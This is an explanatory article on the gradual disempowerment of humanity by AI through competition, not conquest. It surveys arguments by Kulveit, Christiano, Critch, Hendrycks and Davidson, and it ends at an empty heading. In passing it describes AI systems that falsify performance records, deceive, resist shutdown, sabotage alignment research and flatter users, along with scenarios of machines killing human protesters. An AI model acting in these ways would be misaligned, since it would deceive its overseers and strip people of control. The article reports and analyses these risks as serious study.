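# Could AI gradually replace humans without conquering them?

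## What it means to be replaced rather than conquered

The gradual replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical process in which people and institutions keep choosing machines for work, decisions and company until humans no longer shape their own future, without any machine having attacked them. In the more familiar story of an AI takeover, an AI system might break into an electricity grid's control software, lock the engineers out and threaten a blackout to get its way. In gradual replacement, a utility company might give demand forecasting to an AI system because the system forecasts better. A few years later it hands over the balancing of supply and demand, then maintenance planning, then the training of its remaining staff. Customers get cheaper power throughout, and few people object. After twenty years no living person can run the grid, so the company could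 not take back control even if it wanted to.

The break-in is an example of conquest, in which AI systems seize control against human resistance, by force, sabotage or deception. The utility shows substitution, in which people hand roles, values or reproduction to AI systems through many separate choices, without force. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by an organisation that advises people on which global problems to work on, treats substitution as a danger that could remain even if engineers prevented AI systems from seeking power or scheming. The profile also describes the likelihood of any of this as very uncertain.

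The line between replacement and conquest is not always clear. If the forecasting system had falsified its accuracy record to get its next role, that would have been a slow conquest by deception, but outsiders might not have been able to tell the difference for years. Replacement can also make conquest easier, since a system that already runs the grid doesn't have to break into it.

### Agents and alignment

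Much of the argument depends on AI agents, which choose intermediate steps, act, examine the result and continue without approval at every stage. A chatbot that answers a question and stops, by contrast, leaves the next move to a person. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat this autonomy as a matter of engineering and deployment that implies nothing about consciousness. They also distinguish how much freedom an operator grants an agent from how reliably the agent uses it, since a company can give broad permissions to a mediocre agent or closely supervise an excellent one.

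Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want, and misalignment is the shortfall. An agent told to cut a power grid's running costs is misaligned in a small way if it lets a hospital's backup line decay because nobody mentioned the hospital. Conquest stories usually involve something worse, an agent that has goals in conflict with human interests and is capable enough to act on them, though it need not hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action can be useful to a system whatever its final goal, but they add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

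Substitution does not require a misaligned agent, since every system at the utility could do exactly what its manager asked. Any misalignment would lie in the institution. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies, states and cultures would drift away from human interests as they came to need people less, a process they called gradual disempowerment.

### Roles, values and reproduction

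Roles are the easiest of the three to observe. They include jobs, official positions and relationships. An AI system can take the place of a soldier, a tax inspector, an adviser or a friend. People can take back a role as long as somebody still knows how to fill it.

Control over a society's values could pass to machines even if people kept every position of authority, because people learn what to want from the culture around them, and machines may come to produce much of that culture. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive content, which starts as entertainment and ends up changing preferences and political outcomes.

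Replacement could extend to reproduction. People may have fewer children, and AI systems may come to design and build their successors without human help.

Any of the three can happen without the others, so evidence about one settles little about the rest. A society could give nearly all its work to machines and still raise large families in their grandparents' faith. Another could keep full employment but shrink because adults preferred artificial company to marriage. Predicting that AI will take most jobs is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting that it will replace humanity, and writers on both sides of the debate sometimes confuse the two.

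### Four places the process could end

Substitution could stop at several points, and people who say that humans will "lose control" may have any of them in mind.

| End state | Who directs events | How people live | Is humanity replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative disempowerment | AI systems to a growing extent; the human share of influence shrinks | Well off, perhaps richer than today | Only if the share becomes negligible and people cannot win it back |
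| Power concentration | A few people, who control nearly everything through AI | At the mercy of the few | No: some humans have displaced the rest |
| Absolute disempowerment | AI systems | Unable to secure even basic needs | Yes, if the condition is permanent |
| Extinction | AI systems, or nobody | No humans remain | Yes, if AI systems carry on in their place |

Relative disempowerment is the hardest to judge. A shrinking share does not prove harm, since a country's share of world output can fall while its inhabitants grow richer. 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems expertly run a society of happy people. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that people could be numerous and prosperous and still have suffered an existential loss, meaning a permanent and drastic cut in what humanity could become. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends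 partly on a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter, so someone who cares only about welfare will not share it.

Power concentration doesn't count as replacement because humans still make the decisions, though that may be little comfort to most people. It could also lead to replacement, since rulers who depend on AI systems for their army and administration may end up in the same position as the utility's managers.

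Extinction is replacement only if something takes humanity's place. If a pandemic killed everyone and the machines then rusted, humanity would have ended without being replaced. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the disappearance of the species from the destruction of humanity's future potential, because successors might carry civilisation on. They count extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also destroy that potential, and they say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve it must define continuity. This includes successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Predicting extinction also requires far more evidence than predicting the other end states. People live scattered across the planet and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, so an argument that AI would wreck global institutions does not establish what would happen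 to the survivors.

The same paper also discusses irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a working civilisation. This is not replacement either, because the power grid is down and neither people nor machines run it.

### The test of permanence

People often delegate without losing anything important. Airline passengers do not fly the plane, and most voters could not draft a budget. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a two-part standard for distinguishing ordinary delegation from replacement. Under this standard, humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence alone nor a temporary loss of control meets the standard.

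They describe the gradual route as a sequence. First, authority over important decisions passes to AI systems. People then gradually lose the practical ability to shape goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangement. Eventually they have no realistic way to get that ability back, and the loss is permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. At the utility, the early years show only that authority was transferred. The sequence stops there if the company keeps a reserve of trained operators, working manual controls and a contract it can cancel. If it keeps only the legal right to switch the system off, and nobody can run the grid afterwards, the company has authority in name only.

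A little notation makes the standard more exact. Let *H*(*t*) be the effective influence that people have at time *t*, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Let *F* be some hazardous process, such as the steady automation of government, and let *Q* be the probability that people keep their influence, or eventually regain it, given *F*. The probability of permanent loss is then

P(permanent loss | *F*) = 1 − *Q*.

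*H* describes a state of affairs and *Q* describes a prospect, so one can be high while the other is low. A country under military occupation may have a low *H* and a high *Q* if its exiled parliament and civil servants are ready to return. At the utility in its tenth year, *H* looks high because managers still overrule the software now and then, but *Q* is low because the last people who could run the grid are about to retire. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim to have measured either quantity, and they set no threshold at which influence stops being meaningful. Their scale also doesn't specify how influence must be spread among people, so different scorers could rate a world with ten human rulers high or low.

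The notation exposes a gap in some estimates of AI risk. Let *E* be any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment) and *C* a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

AI can gradually replace humans without any single disaster taking place. An analyst who estimates the total risk by adding up only the risks of disasters has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that there is no risk of humans being replaced in this way.

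The test is hard to apply because permanence is a claim about the future. A long delay in recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible, and any proof would come too late to act on. It is also unclear whether a revolution that costs millions of lives would count as a "realistic" means of restoration. The test works better as a definition than as a warning. To give a warning, an observer would have to watch the things that restoration depends on, which for Sienicki and Sienicki include effective decision rights, options for replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

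### From Butler to the present debate

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius, which proposed that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler expected that, without a war, people would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people. They would probably live better for it, since the machines would need them for repairs and above all for reproduction. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this had already become impossible, people were "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", which is close to a test of whether the change is permanent. How seriously he meant the letter is uncertain, and he reworked the material in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in 1951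 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. The 80,000 Hours reading list includes more recent related works, among them Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues gave the debate its present name, and in October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought it to a general audience.

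### Where AI stands in late 2026

Butler's machines needed people to make them. Machines still depend on people, though less than they did even a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks one measure of this change. Its staff record how long skilled people take to do many different tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

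A model that fails half the time still needs somebody to catch the failures, and the 27-hour horizon covers work whose success is easy to check. The models did worse on METR's tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a ministry or raising a child is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, so the 27-hour figure is a poor guide to how soon machines could take over such roles.

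Machine reproduction, in Butler's sense, would appear first in the laboratories that build AI. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research overall. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people step in, but not how much of the thinking they do. By late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors.

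Evidence from Anthropic, a rival laboratory, points to a larger effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

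## The case that competition alone would displace people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition, not just more capable machines, would lead people to hand over so much work that they lost their influence. Firms, governments and individuals each adopt whatever works better or costs less, and those who refuse lose ground to competitors. Human influence shrinks as a side effect, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

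They set out the argument as six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate human action, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
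4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift at once, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the difference between explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from people's deliberate efforts to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or paying more for a product whose maker they approve of. Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for people. A king who cares nothing for his subjects still loses revenue when they starve, and a factory owner who despises his workers still has to pay them enough to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect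 that implicit alignment matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes the argument hard to test. Even in the closest cases, such as states that live off oil, the rulers still need human soldiers and clerks.

### What ties the economy, culture and the state to people

An ordinary person can buy a cup of coffee because they have earned money by working, and farmers, hauliers and baristas want that money. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks that machines could not do. AI may be able to do those tasks too. Households would then lose their wages, and with them most of their power to decide what the economy produces,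 while AI systems made more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. There might be little early warning. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

In the paper's account, culture is a population of ideas, habits and beliefs that compete to spread, and until now they have all needed human carriers. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, gave the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that by his account rejected both violence and sex, in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. AI systems can already write stories and arguments, and in time they might do so largely for one another. A belief could then spread without keeping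 any human community alive. AI could also refine material that exploits human weaknesses faster than societies could learn to resist it. The evidence so far is slight. The paper's main example is "Sydney", a volatile chatbot persona from 2023 that later models from other companies could easily imitate, with little actual harm.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, credit this need with much of what citizens have gained, since rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated armies had reason to extend schooling and political rights. Rulers also face limits in a crisis, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automation would make states less dependent on citizens in each of these roles. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, much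 as oil revenue does in a rentier state. Automated weapons would not refuse an order on grounds of conscience, and good enough surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Officials might also leave the drafting of laws to AI until citizens could no longer understand the law without a machine to explain it.

### The pressures on a single firm

Suppose the managers of a freight company would rather keep their human dispatchers, while their rivals let AI systems set routes and prices. The rivals decide faster and charge less. They can also expand more easily, because a good human dispatcher takes years to train, while a company with one good AI dispatcher can run a hundred copies day and night for the cost of the computing. Employers of people must also pay a minimum wage and social contributions, follow safety rules and handle payroll paperwork. Few equivalent obligations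 apply to AI systems, and nobody pays social contributions for software. Kulveit and colleagues called this a "regulatory vacuum" in January 2025, which was too strong, since the European Union had already passed its AI Act.

The remaining pressure begins before the software can replace anyone. If the managers expect to automate dispatching in five years, they have little reason to take on apprentices now, and young people have little reason to learn the trade. Five years later skilled dispatchers are scarce and expensive, and the software compares well with the few who are left, so the expectation of automation has helped to bring it about. Duvenaud expects investors to reason the same way about universities and other institutions that develop human skills.

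He also thinks goodwill towards human workers would not protect them. Once machines perform surgery better than surgeons, a hospital that puts a person in charge of an operation will look reckless. He compares this to bringing a child to work and letting the child do the surgery.

Many economists would object that people can always find work at some wage, because the principle of comparative advantage says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts it would keep people employed. Hiring somebody costs more than the wage, because people need supervision, make mistakes and cause delays. If those costs exceed what the person adds, no positive wage makes the hire worthwhile. He points out that firms would not want to employ twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin,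 added that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. Neither said when this would happen, though Wiblin thought mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive.

### A worked example of selection

The freight industry can change without any of its managers changing their mind. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the general process, selection, which takes place wherever the members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Selection does not require genes. Companies meet the conditions if they differ in how much they delegate to AI, keep most of their methods from one quarter to the next, and grow at different rates.

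Suppose that companies which delegate everything to AI hold 10% of a market and outgrow the rest by 5% a quarter. (The numbers are for illustration and come from no measurement.) If *p* is their share of the market after *t* quarters, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (0.10 / 0.90) × 1.05^*t*.

The delegating companies start at one-ninth the combined size of the others. To hold half the market they must equal the others, so the ratio has to grow ninefold. At 5% growth a quarter, this takes about 45 quarters, or a little over 11 years. Another 45 quarters would bring them to 90%. In the first quarter they gain less than half a percentage point, which a rival could easily put down to luck. Around the midpoint they gain more than a point every quarter. The market would change hands even if every cautious manager stayed cautious until retirement.

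The result depends heavily on how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. A lead of 5% a quarter compounds to about 22% a year, which few companies sustain for a decade. With a lead of 1% a quarter, the same change would take 55 years. The example also assumes that full delegation causes no ruinous failures, that customers do not care who makes the decisions, and that cautious companies never copy their rivals. Copying would speed the change up. A lasting preference for human service would slow it down or leave the cautious companies a permanent niche.

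A law could stop the delegating companies from gaining market share by removing their advantage. After five years, when they hold about 23% of the market, a government might require a qualified person to approve every large contract, investment and dismissal. If the approvals cancel the companies' whole 5% advantage, their share stays at about 23%. If the government bans full delegation and enforces the ban, their share falls to zero. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could thwart selection, but he thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

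Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces a company's profit, the more the company gains by evading it, for instance by paying someone to approve everything without reading it. Countries compete as well, and the strongest economies might end up in the states whose people had lost the most influence. At ordinary growth rates, however, this shift would be slow. If permissive countries outgrew strict ones by 3% a year, their share of the combined economy would take about 74 years to rise from 10% to 50%, which leaves time to negotiate a treaty. The pressure would be much greater if AI made economies grow several times faster than they do now.

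Researchers also disagree about how far rivalry forces states to neglect their citizens. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that at a conference he helped organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on welfare. Another researcher responded with a model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and both still spend heavily on their people.

Even with no law, the example shows only that AI would come to run the companies. A fully automated company could obey its shareholders and pay them all its profit, and it might grow as fast as one that ignored them. The argument still needs a reason why the winning companies would stop serving people.

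Hendrycks attributes the displacement to traits of the agents themselves. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will tend to do better. Over many rounds of copying and adjustment, the agents that spread most would be those willing to deceive, gather power and resist being switched off. Hendrycks calls them selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He applies this broad definition even to an AI that leaves a worker jobless, so a forecasting system that does exactly what a utility's managers want could qualify. It is easier to show that selection favours selfish AI in this sense than that it favours AI that betrays its owners.

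Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if every agent were loyal, the owners would be in trouble, because their governments and cultures would need them less and less.

### How trouble spreads from one system to another

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can also influence each other in harmful ways. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people would have a similar motive to lobby and advertise. If they won friendlier laws, they would make more money and could then lobby more.

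Their main example is a remedy that most people would welcome. Suppose automation destroys most wages, and a government taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen enough to live on. Citizens lose leverage over the state because it no longer depends on their taxes, and it gains leverage over them because they depend on its payments. The state then has to keep the economy aligned with human interests just when it has less reason to stay aligned with them itself. Other remedies involve similar tradeoffs. A state that polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens from manipulation gains power over what they believe. Giving citizens more direct control of the state leaves it more exposed to whatever is manipulating them.

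In the interview extracts that Rob Wiblin published, Duvenaud takes the redistribution example further. If a state payment is everyone's only income, political agitation becomes the only way to get richer, and one group's gain may be another's loss. Millions of people would have time to agitate. Governments now have to let people move about freely because the economy needs workers, but a government that no longer needed them would have a strong motive to restrict protest and little reason to hold back. Wiblin sees a tension in people losing political power partly because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agrees that the crackdown would be a response to their strength.

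People who depend on the state can still have political influence. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians court their votes. But the state still needs the taxes and cooperation of workers in the same country, so the position of pensioners is weak evidence about a country where nobody works.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The severity of the harm would depend on whether people lose only their share of influence (relative disempowerment) or also the means to meet their basic needs (absolute disempowerment). Kulveit and colleagues describe both for each of the three systems.

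| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or state payments, while AI systems make most decisions about spending and production | AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop supplying some necessities |
| Culture | Human art thrives in a niche, while AI systems make or select most of what people see | People cannot understand the culture around them, or serve as instruments in its conflicts |
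| State | Services improve and elections continue, but neither voters nor politicians control the important decisions | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they cannot understand |

The paper's example of relative disempowerment in culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of these peoples now produce more elaborate traditional art than before and reach wider audiences, yet they remain marginal in the states where they live. The paper compares absolute disempowerment in the economy to the position of cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence.

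Relative disempowerment doesn't necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment, because rich people with little influence might stay rich. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud argues that nearly all goods and services will become cheaper at first, and people may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling. But after enough doublings, some basic resource such as land or energy will become scarce again. He imagines a small community living on an acre of land, which others come to regard as "criminally decadent" because the same energy could run millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. He compares the pressure on the community to a property tax that pushes an elderly couple out of a house with more rooms than they need.

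Wiblin objected that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system's resources, so people could surely have secured a permanent reserve by then. Duvenaud asked whom they would have made the agreement with. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single city government could decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows house by house with nobody in charge, each new neighbour has a reason to take the next piece. He concluded that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also frightens him because a bad global arrangement might be impossible to undo.

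### What the paper added to earlier warnings

Several parts of the argument appeared earlier in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious system surprising its makers. He expected machine learning to improve people's ability to reach goals they can measure much more than their ability to reach the goals they care about. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. People would correct bad measures for a while, but eventually the whole system would become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Meanwhile, people would be getting richer, so even well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

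Christiano also described a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a war or some other shock makes recovery impossible, and then stop cooperating. He presented both endings as results of developers failing to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano on the difficulty of overseeing AI labour that is too fast, large and complex for people to follow, but they argue that society could drift away from human interests even if each system did as it was told.

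Their picture of the economy is closest to that of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) describes a scenario in which software automates management and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people large quantities of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Eventually they use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

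Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, friends walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front, and anyone who wanders off will probably hurry to catch up. If competition works like this, fixing one company or one AI system will not be enough, and somebody has to reduce the competitive pressure itself. The repeated ending illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it, because Critch wrote all the versions.

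Kulveit and colleagues quote a later account of the production web, published in 2023 by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and say it matches their own scenario. They also explain why economies served people in the first place. They treat culture and the state as systems that could go wrong by themselves, whereas the governments in Critch's stories mainly fail to keep up with the companies. They cite Hendrycks's argument that evolution favours selfish species, probably including future AIs, but they apply the idea of selection to beliefs and customs as well as to machines.

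### One path from displacement to death

Critch later wrote a more detailed story with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories. Four involve intentional killing, by states, other institutions, a few individuals or an AI. The fifth is unintentional, and the paper's example of it begins with ordinary office work.

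By 2026, language models handle much of the business correspondence in many industries. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people grow fond of them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. Many of the robots argue that they are sentient, because somebody has trained or asked them to. Some countries give them legal rights, and in time the right to hold office. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers of goods. Humans become a minority of customers and voters. In one region after another, landowners find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure pay better than crops. Food runs short, and in some places people are poisoned by pollution that does not affect machines. Peaceful protests fail because the protesters have neither money nor votes. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the remaining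 humans starve within a few years after farming collapses.

Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as a possibility to avoid, not as inevitable. Its dates look very early, since robots would have to go from rare to commonplace and win legal personhood in about three years. The legal step is the weakest. If robots cannot own property or vote, they cannot themselves outbid people for farmland or outvote them, although companies that own robots might still outbid people. The scenario also involves some conquest. People lose their position without a fight, but machines then use force, including killing protesters, to keep them from regaining it.

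### How likely the authors think it is

Kulveit and colleagues give no joint probability, but they quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He thought the process would most likely begin in the 2030s, in which case he expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050.

Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to extracts Wiblin published. This is his total for sudden and gradual loss of control, which Wiblin had asked him to separate. He thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment, followed by an alignment failure or some other much faster takeover. By "doom" he means a world in which almost everything he values is gone, even if humans aren't extinct. He would include a world where people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody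 ever runs.

Duvenaud's estimate also depends on his values. He expects competition to produce successors that care about little besides growth, and he counts the replacement of humanity as doom even if the successors are fairly interesting. Wiblin asked what Duvenaud's estimate would be if he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5–10%, with the remaining danger being a stable world power that locked in the wrong values. Most of his pessimism therefore comes from his forecast that competition will prevail and his judgement that the resulting future would be bad.

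Duvenaud was much less sure about how people would become poor. Wiblin suggested that humans would own the AI systems and collect the profits. Duvenaud said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small share of the machine economy's income for ever, and he called it plausible that they would keep it. A small share could be enough, because if the machine economy grew to a thousand times the size of today's world economy, as he thinks it might, a thousandth of its output would equal everything the world now produces. But he worries that the owners would by then produce nothing and decide nothing, and would depend on others to keep respecting their property.

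## The case that people would stay in control

Duvenaud could not explain for certain why the owners of AI would lose their share of its income, and several critics begin their arguments there. They accept that machines may do nearly all the work but doubt that everybody would lose control as a result.

### Power concentration without misalignment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson (2025) argues that every convincing version of the process either depends on misaligned AI or ends in power concentration. He wrote the piece after a couple of days with the paper and called his own piece very rough, but the paper's authors replied at length.

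Davidson argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the machines and collect the income from them. Machines may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still choose what to pay for. People harmed by addictive content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. He agrees with the paper that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, but he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose power too.

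Perhaps only a few dozen people would be in control, running the leading states and AI companies. If engineers had solved alignment, each could have a truthful AI assistant, far smarter than any human adviser, that would warn them if they were heading for disaster. Small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly can usually keep a bargain, because anyone who cheats faces retaliation later. Davidson suggests that, at worst, these leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then control whatever the delegates won.

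He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. The number is his judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. It is also little reassurance to anyone outside the few dozen, because it covers only the disempowerment of all humans.

Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people. Duvenaud compared a future human surgeon to a child in an operating theatre, and Davidson similarly compares human rulers to a ten-year-old making big decisions, but he concludes that people should let the better decision-maker decide. He would also leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a coup or an AI takeover may be unstoppable by the time anyone sees it coming, whereas a gradual process gives people years to study it with AI's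 help.

### Why a middling level of alignment might not last

Gradual disempowerment is most distinct as a danger if AI stays only partly aligned for years, serving people fairly well but not quite faithfully. Badly misaligned systems would probably seize power, which is conquest, while very well aligned systems would help people out of trouble.

Davidson doubts that this middle state is stable. Developers would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were reasonably willing to help, they would make some progress, and their better-aligned successors would make more. If they were unwilling, progress would stall and people would want to know why. The systems might be sabotaging the research, which would again be a case of AI seeking power. Or they might care only about the reward for each task, and so neither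 help much nor hide anything. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it, and might end up with either a truly aligned system or one that seeks power on a global scale.

Davidson allows that the middle state could persist anyway, or that developers could learn how to align AI with human interests and choose not to. His argument also assumes that AI will be good at alignment research. Some of that research is deciding what to measure, and models did poorly at that in METR's tests. If AI is much better at work with checkable answers than at work requiring judgement, alignment could stay half solved for longer than he expects.

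### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson also tried to build the strongest scenario against his own view. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI models for particular customers. The AI systems do not seek power, but they spend some of the resources they handle on ends of their own. People who use these systems still get ahead of people who don't. The users adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that humans have no right to judge an AI's goals, even making paperclips. They also claim not to care what happens in 20 years. Companies sell them AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. People who object start fewer companies and use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

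In this story, governments fail to agree on a halt because neither side can verify the other's AI. A proper check would require an AI to inspect all the training data and code, and each side fears that the inspecting AI would pass on what it learned. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use systems that return less than 1% of the value they produce and keep the rest for their own purposes. The leaders do not expect to die, so they have less reason to stop this.

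In a second version, engineers have solved alignment. AI companies could sell honest systems, but these make the companies look bad, and customers prefer flattery. The companies come to believe their own publicity, and eventually even their owners and staff have no honest AI to consult. A few people keep honest systems and invest well, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and are outnumbered in any vote on how to use the rest.

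Davidson found all this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though still not a large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want honest answers for themselves. Cultures tend to change radically when older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer, which could slow such change. A commenter objected that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, once they are out of work and out of touch, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone.

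### Is misalignment required?

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad, he thinks all humans could still lose their influence to such systems. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment. Davidson disagreed about more than the definition. He answered that even if AI were aligned only in the first sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

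Participants disagreed about whether people who keep formal power would also keep control. Kulveit noted that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with ministers approving what they are given. AI that obeyed a president personally would be a large step towards dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight it. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like conquest. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers can lose that power without a fight.

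A co-author of the paper argued that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power, after which his AI would do as it pleased with his domain. If enough rulers took such deals, the rest would have to follow to keep up. Davidson asked why the ruler would not hand over control to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author mainly answered that safe systems will probably perform worse than unsafe ones, so competition will stop people from using the safe ones even if they exist. The co-author also called this outcome misalignment, but a kind that would happen even though people knew how to prevent it.

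Another exchange under Davidson's post suggests that the two causes work together. If the economy still needed people, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic, just as most terrible governments have not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The same misalignment could be fatal once people were no longer needed. Davidson could then be right that disempowering everyone requires misalignment, and Kulveit could be right that misalignment becomes deadly because people have stopped being useful.

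### Honest advisers

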